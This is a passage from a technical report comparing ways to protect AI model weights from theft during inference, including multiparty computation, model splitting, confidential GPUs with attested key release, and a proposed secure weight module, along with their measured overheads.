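| Numbers for the weight, 7 | 2 and 9 | 9 and 7 | 7 and 2 |
| Numbers for the input, 2 | 5 and 1 | 1 and 7 | 7 and 5 |
| Total of its three products | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Random mask | 4 | 3 | 4 |
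| Masked total | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Numbers for the answer, after the messages | 6 and 5 | 5 and 3 | 3 and 6 |

The masked totals add up to 14, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 11, as does 7 × 2. The masks themselves add up to 11, which leaves no remainder, so they don't change the answer. Each server now has only one number for the answer but needs two for the next multiplication, so each sends its masked total to a neighbour. Without the masks, a server could learn something about the numbers it is not supposed to have.

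A layer of a language model computes each result by adding up thousands of products. The servers can do this addition before they send anything, so each server needs to send only one masked total per result.

### Why softmax is expensive

Models also use functions that are neither additions nor multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and a language model uses it to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. It takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total. Dong and colleagues replace this with steps that work on shares:

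1. The servers find the largest score and subtract it from all the others, so that no score is above zero.
2. For each resulting score *x*, they approximate the exponential as (1 + *x*/32)³², by squaring five times. When *x* is −1 this gives 0.362, and the exact value is 0.368. Scores below −14 count as zero.
3. They add up the exponentials, calculate one divided by the total, and multiply every exponential by the result.

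The servers must exchange messages for each squaring and finish it before starting the next. Comparisons take even more exchanges, because no server can read the numbers being compared and any of their digits can determine which is larger.

A function called GeLU follows one of four formulas, depending on the size of its input. Since no server may learn which formula applies, the servers evaluate all four and multiply the unwanted results by hidden zeros. Functions like softmax and GeLU take the most effort when computing on shares, whereas multiplying by the weights takes most of the effort in ordinary inference.

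### PUMA's results

Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three CPU-only cloud servers, each with 128 threads and a terabyte of memory. A message between servers and its reply took 0.1 milliseconds.

| Tokens in the prompt | Tokens produced | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122 seconds | 0.9 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 200 seconds | 1.8 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 365 seconds | 3.9 GB |

The abstract gives "around 5 minutes" per token, and *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods for AI services, repeats the figure. The measured times are somewhat shorter. The first token after an eight-token prompt took 200 seconds, and the second took another 164. But the prompts were very short, and four extra prompt tokens added 78 seconds. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take more than five hours to process.

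In a published example, PUMA produced the same tokens as LLaMA-7B run normally. On smaller models, its test scores were within 0.011 of the original models' scores.

PUMA also needs much more memory. It stores each number in 8 bytes and gives every server two numbers per weight, so each server uses 16 bytes for a weight that normally takes two. A two-terabyte model would therefore need 16 terabytes on each server and 48 in total.

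### Faster systems since 2023

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on hidden data. Among fully protected models that use all their weights for every token, the largest had 0.34 billion weights in 2022 and 13 billion in 2024. Nobody had run a larger one by July 2026.

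Das and colleagues also used published measurements to project what running a model with 70 billion weights would require. They estimated that ordinary inference for such a model takes tens of milliseconds per token on a single GPU machine. The last column below assumes 50 milliseconds per token.

| System | Servers or parties | Measured per token | Projected per token, 70 billion weights | Times slower than ordinary inference |
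|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024), on GPUs | Two, plus a dealer | 23–38 seconds and 12–19 GB, for 7–13 billion weights | 115 seconds, 58 GB | 2,300 |
| PUMA (2023), on ordinary processors | Three | 164 seconds and 2.1 GB, for 7 billion | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 32,000 |
| BumbleBee (2025), on ordinary processors | Two | 832 seconds and 5.6 GB, for 7 billion | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 170,000 |

All three assume a semi-honest attacker, who follows the procedure correctly but tries to learn from whatever passes through the machine. Part of the gap for PUMA and BumbleBee comes from running them without GPUs. The systems' evaluations also measure different things, and Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of the 62.

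SIGMA's times leave out a large preparation step. A dealer first has to send the two servers single-use keys, which for 70 billion weights would total about 1.4 terabytes per token. Sending them at 9.4 gigabits per second would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the calculation. The dealer also needs protection, because the servers exchange numbers hidden by masks that the dealer chose, and an attacker who controlled both the dealer and one server could remove the masks.

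Progress since SIGMA has been modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used the same general approach on two GPU servers and again assumed a semi-honest attacker. It ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA on several smaller language models and exchanged 9 to 16 percent less data. If the best speedup carried over to a model with 13 billion weights, each token would take about 25 seconds.

CryptoMoE ran a larger model, with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE ran one with 70 billion weights by encrypting only part of the model, which Das and colleagues consider weaker protection.

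*Federated Inference* (2026) compares ordinary and multiparty inference on the same processor, using a much simpler network. Ordinary inference took about 0.4 milliseconds. The multiparty software took 75 milliseconds even when it ran as a single party and sent no messages, so computation alone made it nearly 200 times slower. Going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds. A 3-of-5 arrangement would therefore probably be slower than PUMA's 2-of-3.

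If PUMA's running time kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, a model that used a trillion weights for every token would need about 6.5 hours per token. A 500-token answer would take more than four months. This estimate extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have measured. GPUs would shorten the time, but even with a thousandfold speedup, each token would take about 23 seconds.

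### A single server with encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets one server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to run a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Processing a 128-token prompt took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware.

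Fan and colleagues' system would not stop a weight thief, because it encrypts only the user's data and leaves the weights unencrypted on the server. They state that they do not try to protect the weights. Encrypting the weights too would mean multiplying pairs of encrypted numbers throughout the model, which takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Someone would also have to guard the decryption key, although several custodians could each hold part of it.

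Costs like these led *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) to call protected hardware the only practical way to protect a running language model.

### Who can still see the weights

Most research on private inference aims to keep users' prompts from the company that runs the model. Das and colleagues count 49 of 62 systems as protecting both the prompt and the model, but by this they mean hiding the weights from the user. In the usual two-party arrangement, the user's computer and the company's server compute together, but the server has all the weights, so an intruder there could copy them without breaking the cryptography. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, though their method can also work with weights that the two servers share.

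PUMA hides the weights from each of its three servers. This was the main goal of an earlier system, *MOBIUS* (Kitai, Cruz and colleagues, 2018). In its example, a hospital trains a model and wants doctors to use it through a cloud company without letting the company see the model. The hospital splits the model among *n* servers, and an attacker who controls fewer than *t* of them learns nothing about the weights. The test network recognised handwritten digits in 0.76 seconds, but it was tiny, and each of its weights could only be +1 or −1.

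The owner must have the whole model before PUMA can split it, so a thief could still steal all the weights from the machines that trained the model or from any backups. The dealer's copy in the 1995 scheme poses a similar risk. PUMA also does not protect against distillation.

### Three servers, one operator

PUMA's guarantee depends on the servers not colluding. If one company runs all three under the same administrator, stealing that administrator's account is enough to get the weights. Separate servers would still make theft harder for an intruder or engineer with access to only one of them.

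Dauterman and colleagues point out that many academic designs assume the servers will not collude, without explaining who would run them. Some real services have found separate operators. Firefox, for example, collects browser usage statistics with one server it runs itself and another run by the nonprofit ISRG. But Dauterman and colleagues found that companies offering to guard cryptocurrency keys often split a key across several devices but set up all the devices themselves, so customers could not check that the split was real.

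As a cheaper alternative, Dauterman and colleagues propose letting outsiders audit the servers. The servers would use secure hardware, preferably from different makers, to prove which code each was running, and a permanent log would record every change. This would expose secretly altered software. But they acknowledge that a dishonest developer could still publish an update with a hidden flaw that auditors would struggle to find.

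Independent operators' servers would also tend to be further apart, which slows the calculation. Servers can reply to each other within 0.1 milliseconds only if they are within about ten kilometres of each other. At that delay, a thousand exchanges in sequence take a tenth of a second. Between continents, where the delay is 100 milliseconds, they take 100 seconds. Limited bandwidth adds further delay. Das and colleagues calculate that, at 100 megabits per second, the data exchanged for a single token of a 70-billion-weight model would take 24 to 77 minutes to send.

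This traffic would also far exceed RAND's suggested limits on outgoing data. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so the SL4 limit of 5 percent would allow seven gigabytes a year. Even if PUMA's projected 21 gigabytes per token is the total for all three servers, each server would reach its yearly limit after one token.

### Intruders who move between the servers

No published inference system appears to assume an attacker who moves between servers over time (a mobile adversary) or to refresh secret shares of the weights during service. *PUMA* allows for an attacker who controls one server and does not describe replacing the stored weight shares, so an intruder could rebuild the model from shares copied from two servers months apart. *Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) assumes a static attacker. Sharma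 and Srivastava's scheme plans for a mobile adversary but protects only a key.

The semi-honest assumption fits slow theft better, since a patient intruder has good reason to copy what a server holds without disturbing it. An attacker who made the server send false numbers might learn more, but only four of the 62 systems clearly guard against such an attack. *Comet* (2025) reports that this protection makes inference significantly less efficient.

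### Splitting a model by layers

Giving each party some of the model's actual layers takes much less computation. The first party runs the prompt through its layers using ordinary calculations and sends the results to the next party, which does the same. Nobody can run the complete model without the others' cooperation. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied this approach in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* because they considered multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption too computationally demanding for training large networks.

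However, each party can read its own layers and might try to replace the missing ones. To measure how much work that would take, Martic and colleagues trained a network, reset one part to random values and trained it again, assuming the attacker had all the training data. They divided the amount of training needed to recover the original performance by the amount needed to reach it the first time. A result of 1 would mean that having the rest of the model did not reduce the training the attacker needed.

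Recovering the full performance of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, took about 40 percent of the original training. Recovering part of it often took much less. The type and position of the missing weights mattered more than their number, which made little difference. ResNet50 was easier to restore partially, possibly because its skip connections, which carry information past some layers, spread what the network has learned more widely. Language models normally have skip connections too. Game-playing networks were harder to restore, partly because the attacker had to collect useful experience again. Restoring them became much easier when Martic and colleagues let the attacker use the original network's stored experience.

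These results don't give the guarantee of Shamir's secret sharing, where too few shares reveal nothing. An attacker with four-fifths of a split model already knows four-fifths of the weights. The 40 percent figure is also only for the best method Martic and colleagues tried, and they thought much faster ones probably existed. An attacker might also see the data passing between parties. Someone who held the layers on both sides of a missing one would see its inputs and outputs, which can be enough to solve for an ordinary layer's weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that little research has followed and calls for more tests.

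*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of splitting and is the closest thing to share refresh in a working model. In its setting, volunteers train and run a model together, each holding a few layers. An attacker could collect all the layers by repeatedly rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the layers in ways that cancel out.

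In a simplified two-step model, the first step multiplies the input by 6 and the second multiplies that by 5, so the result is 30 times the input. The parties pick a random number, say 2, then multiply the first step by it and divide the second by it. The steps become 12 and 2.5, which still give 30 times the input. An attacker who combines the old first step with the new second step gets 15 times the input instead. The real system does this with large grids of numbers, and the parties must delete the random values afterwards.

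Long and colleagues tested PUMA on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. Changing the layers every 30 seconds added 3 percent to response time, and 10,000 changes left the models' accuracy essentially the same. When they tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched parts, they needed at least 60 percent of the data required to train one from scratch.

This addresses the mobile adversary with a tiny fraction of PUMA's overhead, but it protects against fewer attacks. An attacker who holds every part at once has a working model, and one who holds a few parts can read real, though transformed, weights. The 60 percent figure, like the earlier 40 percent, covers only the attacks the researchers tried. Das and colleagues report that attackers have recovered weights from other systems that relied on shuffling data rather than full cryptographic protection.

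## Confidential GPUs: reassembling weights only inside protected hardware

PUMA keeps the weights split while a model runs, which makes the model thousands of times slower. Confidential computing lets a machine reassemble the weights, but only inside hardware that hides its memory from whoever operates the machine. In published tests on Nvidia chips, this slowed a language model's output by anywhere from almost nothing to 39 percent, depending largely on the software. Confidential computing is faster than PUMA but gives a weaker guarantee, because an attacker who defeats the protection on one machine may get the whole model.

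### From storage to the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. In the design, the developer encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The machine that will run the model contains an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. (The "weight enclaves" in the draft SL5 standard are something else, namely isolated groups of machines.)

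The program inside the enclave is a general-purpose loader with no secrets in it, so outsiders can inspect it. It obtains the weights as follows:

1. The machine copies the encrypted weights into the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs a document that contains the fingerprint and the temporary public key. This signed document is the attestation.
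4. A key management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
6. The enclave opens the message with its private key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

An intruder who controls the rest of the machine can see every message pass by but cannot open the one with the key.

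The GPU is a separate chip, so the protection has to extend to it. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have their own confidential mode. In one arrangement, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its enclave and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so both chips have to be secure. In another, the GPU obtains the key itself and the processor only passes on data it cannot decrypt.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone who relies on the program to be able to inspect its source code. They also suggest that several parties compile the code separately and check that they get identical results. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the computer that compiles the program could add code to copy out the weights, and the developer might approve the altered program's fingerprint.

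### Where custodians could approve the release

The key management service could require approval from any three of five custodians before releasing the key, though it would still have the whole key. Alternatively, each custodian could hold a share of the key, check the enclave's attestation and send the share encrypted for that enclave, which would rebuild the key inside. In this design, the custodians could refresh their shares as in the 1995 scheme.

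No AI developer appears to have published a system that does this for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not discuss thresholds. The draft SL5 standard comes close, since it calls for two people to authorise operations on the keys that protect weights. The Internet Computer already uses a related scheme, in which a machine passes on the key that unlocks its disk only after voters have approved the new software.

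Custodians add little protection if they all use the same software to check attestations, because a single flaw in it could mislead all of them, much as one false display misled the signers at Bybit. Separate checks would take extra work because the makers of confidential hardware have no common standard for verifying attestations, as *AI Security Priorities* points out.

The location of the key service also affects what the custodians can control.

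| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the cloud provider that runs the model | It may already support attestation | Anyone who takes over the account or the provider can change the rules for release |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud provider cannot change the rules | The developer has to build a secure service and connect it over an outside network |
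| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected hardware | It is difficult to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights, edits the policy that controls who may use the key, and decrypts them. Requiring three approvals for each release would not stop this if one administrator could remove the requirement, so the custodians would have to approve changes to the policy too.

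According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for putting the key service inside the enclave. That leaves less room for secret sharing, because outside custodians cannot hold shares of a key that never leaves the enclave. They can only approve the software allowed to use it.

Developers also have to revoke those approvals. If a developer retires an enclave program after finding a security flaw but forgets to remove its fingerprint from the approved list, an attacker can start the old program, which will pass attestation and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw.

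For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until an enclave needs the key. This is practical because an enclave needs the key only when the model starts.

### After the model starts

Once the enclave has decrypted the weights, the custodians no longer help protect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a test on Nvidia's B300 chip in which loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds. At that speed, a server that restarted once a week would spend about 0.05 percent of the week loading the model and would hold all of it in memory the rest of the time.

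An attacker then has to break into only one enclave, and a popular model needs many. In an illustrative case, a developer runs 1,000 enclaves, each with a full copy of the weights and an independent 0.01 percent chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached that year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. In practice the risks may not be independent, because a flaw in the hardware or the shared program could affect all 1,000 at once. A cap on outgoing data would still slow a thief down if it worked independently of the enclave.

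Custodians can still make it harder to get a malicious program into the enclave, because they must approve any new program before it can receive the key. But they cannot stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in a program they have approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how the program reads incoming data could let an attacker run code inside the enclave, where the weights are readable.

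Pattern Labs and Anthropic say little about erasing the weights. They advise developers to destroy the unencrypted copy left over from training once they have an encrypted one, but give no procedure for clearing the enclave when the service stops. They also mention training inside protected hardware, so that an unencrypted copy never exists outside it, but leave the design of such a system to others.

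### Measured slowdowns

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one H100 with and without confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, did the same with larger models on up to eight B200s, a newer chip. The table gives the loss in speed as a percentage of normal speed. Its H100 figures are lower than the 17.7 and 21.1 percent that Wang and colleagues report because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode.

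| Chip and model | GPUs | Load | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Mistral with 7 billion weights | 1 | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| H100, Qwen3 with 30 billion | 1 | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| B200, Qwen3 with 8 billion, standard software | 1 | 16 requests at once | 34% |
| The same | 1 | 64 at once | 39% |
| B200, Nemotron with 120 billion | 1 | 16 at once | 2.8% |
| The same | 1 | 64 at once | 1.7% |
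| B200, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, modified software | 1 | Up to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| B200, MiniMax with 229 billion, modified software | 4 | 32 at once | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 32 at once | About 3% |

Other tests have produced different figures. *Confidential LLM Inference* found losses of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on the B300.

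Model size explains little of this variation. The larger model lost more in the H100 tests, but on the B200 a model with 229 billion weights lost far less than an 8-billion-weight model running on unmodified software. Answer length made a large difference. With eight GPUs, the MiniMax model lost 14 percent of its output when it wrote 256 tokens per answer and about 1 percent when it wrote 2,048.

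An average performance loss can also understate the loss on a nearly full server. Wang and colleagues found that the 30-billion-weight model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 normally. At 32 requests, confidential mode raised the typical wait for the first token from 2.9 seconds to 20.8. They suggest that operators of similar systems start by reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

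The most favourable results come from people with a commercial interest in them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies sell confidential computing. But Asad and Grunseid also published the 39 percent result, and they repeated their main eight-GPU test five times in each of two sessions. Most of Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Wang and colleagues, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, found larger losses on older chips but did not look for the cause.

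All these tests used a single server, but the largest models have up to a few trillion weights and may need several. Asad and Grunseid explain that a GPU in confidential mode cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so data for another server has to pass through the main processors in both servers. They did not measure how much this slows the model, and nobody appears to have published a test of how much confidential mode slows a frontier model spread across servers.

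### Why moving data costs more than computing

The GPU calculates at almost full speed. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that multiplying large grids of numbers ran at 99.8 percent of the normal rate. But copying data from the computer's main memory to the GPU slowed from 55 gigabytes a second to 11.

A GPU normally reads main memory directly. In confidential mode, the processor blocks other devices from reading that memory, so it must encrypt the data and put it in a shared area. The GPU then copies the data from there and decrypts it. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same extra copying on Nvidia's H200. Yin and Wang also found that a program gained nothing by starting several of these transfers at once, because the system handled them one after another.

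The weights are normally transferred this way only once, when the model loads. At the measured speeds, sending two terabytes over one connection would take about three minutes instead of 36 seconds. After that, the weights stay in the GPU's memory, and the processor mostly sends instructions and collects finished tokens. These transfers are tiny but frequent, and each one adds a fixed delay.

Asad and Grunseid measured this delay. Sending the GPU one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each round of tokens, so the extra time should have been

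185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on top of a round that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The software can avoid most of this delay by recording the instructions once and replaying them as a single command. In a simplified test, this cut the time per round from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

The 34 and 39 percent losses had a related cause. The software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the program had to wait for each copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate part of the program. This and other changes cut the loss on a single GPU to below 1 percent.

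Using several GPUs adds a delay that software cannot remove. Each GPU holds part of the model, and the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, which confidential mode encrypts. On four B200s, this encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent. Dividing a model among fewer GPUs reduces the traffic, and the MiniMax model produced 94 percent as much output on four GPUs as on eight. Training involves more of these exchanges. On eight GPUs, confidential mode made training take 11 to 13 percent longer in most tests, and 24 percent longer with a less precise number format.

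Confidential mode's relative overhead may grow as chips get faster, unless the software improves. Yin and Wang report an overhead of about 10 percent on a slower Nvidia chip and about 26 percent on the B300, which finishes its calculations sooner but still has to wait for data transfers. The comparison is approximate because the two machines ran different versions of the serving software.

### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

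In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on confidential hardware, all requiring physical access to a server. Battering RAM and WireTap each placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. Both worked against Intel's SGX, and Battering RAM also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP. A third attack, TEE.fail, worked on servers with a newer type of memory, including those that use Intel's TDX, the technology in most of the speed tests above. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design these products to withstand such physical attacks.

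TEE.fail is especially relevant to key release because it extracted keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs. If five custodians each checked a forged attestation, they would all find a valid signature and could send their shares to the attacker. Raising the threshold would not help unless some custodians had another way to confirm which machine was requesting the shares.

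Thiergart and colleagues say in the draft SL5 standard that commercial threat models, which list the attackers a product should resist, exclude physical attacks. But RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for confidential hardware with protection against physical attack. Products that exclude such attacks do not meet that condition by themselves, so the developer also has to control who can reach the machines.

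Sources also disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid, who did not test security, say they are. Yin and Wang, citing a separate study of Nvidia's design, say the GPU blocks access to this memory but does not encrypt its contents. If Yin and Wang are right, anyone who got past the block could read the weights directly.

Using several GPUs creates another gap. In the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, the operator's software controls the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can use attestation to check the GPUs and the protected virtual machine, but not that software or how it has set up the connections.

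### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

The draft standard would make the AI chip responsible for its own protection, even when an attacker controls the computer around it.

| Requirement for the chip | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Control access to its own memory | The host computer tries to read the weights |
| Encrypt data sent to other chips | Someone taps the connections between them |
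| Prove its identity with keys set during manufacture | An attacker substitutes another device |
| Accept only signed firmware and programs | An intruder loads code that copies the weights |
| Resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted | Someone opens the chip to read its memory or circuits |

A chip that detects tampering might also erase its sensitive data, though the draft leaves the exact response to each organisation.

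Thiergart and colleagues find current products inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, rely on the main processor's enclave to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in the processor can expose the weights on the GPU. Existing chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor and checks the order in which operations run. They list whether suitable chips will arrive in time as an open question.

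### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing most of these layers with a single device, the secure weight module. Like the hardware module RAND suggested for SL5, it would run the model inside a tamper-resistant case and have no command for exporting the weights. The two proposals are not independent, because Sella Nevo was the first author of the RAND study and is a senior author of this paper.

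Existing confidential systems depend on dozens of components, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and a failure in any one can expose the weights. A simpler module would have no operating system or drivers to attack. Its chip would perform only the operations needed to run a model and would keep the weights apart from inputs and results. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. This simplicity might also let engineers prove mathematically that the module has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

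Nobody has built such a module, and the proposal says it is likely several years from being ready for use. Engineers would need to design the specialised chip and a case that could resist attack by a leading state. Tamper-resistance firms estimated that the case alone would take between 18 months and four years. The developers would also have to decide who controls the module's keys and how to update it without weakening its protection. The proposal suggests a target of less than 10 percent performance loss, which cannot be tested without a prototype.

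The outputs are harder to protect. The module would not by itself prevent distillation, though it could reveal less about each answer, add small random changes or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Researchers have spent decades studying how much information devices that protect ordinary encryption keys can safely release, but they have not worked this out for models.

The ranking came from a workshop of 14 experts from industry, government and civil society. The module came eighth in importance, with a score of 35.54, and confidential computing came fourth, with 42.73. The scoring exaggerates the difference because a 5 on the experts' 1-to-5 scale counted as 100 points and a 4 as only 10. With 14 people voting, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise an idea's average by about 6.4 points, nearly the whole gap between the two.

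Both ideas scored low on cost-effectiveness, which also accounted for the effort required and how much work was already under way. The module scored 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance.

*AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure, both companies could benefit from some of the recommendations, mainly those on testing, auditing, standards and the oversight of agents. The disclosure does not mention a financial interest in building the module. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper and told them about these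 interests.

Developers who don't want to wait for the module could build a more restricted facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites built for running models, with only the features needed for that task. It says existing technology is sufficient to build them now, but recommends detailed design work and prototypes first. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry, so RAND proposes them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects instead of general use.
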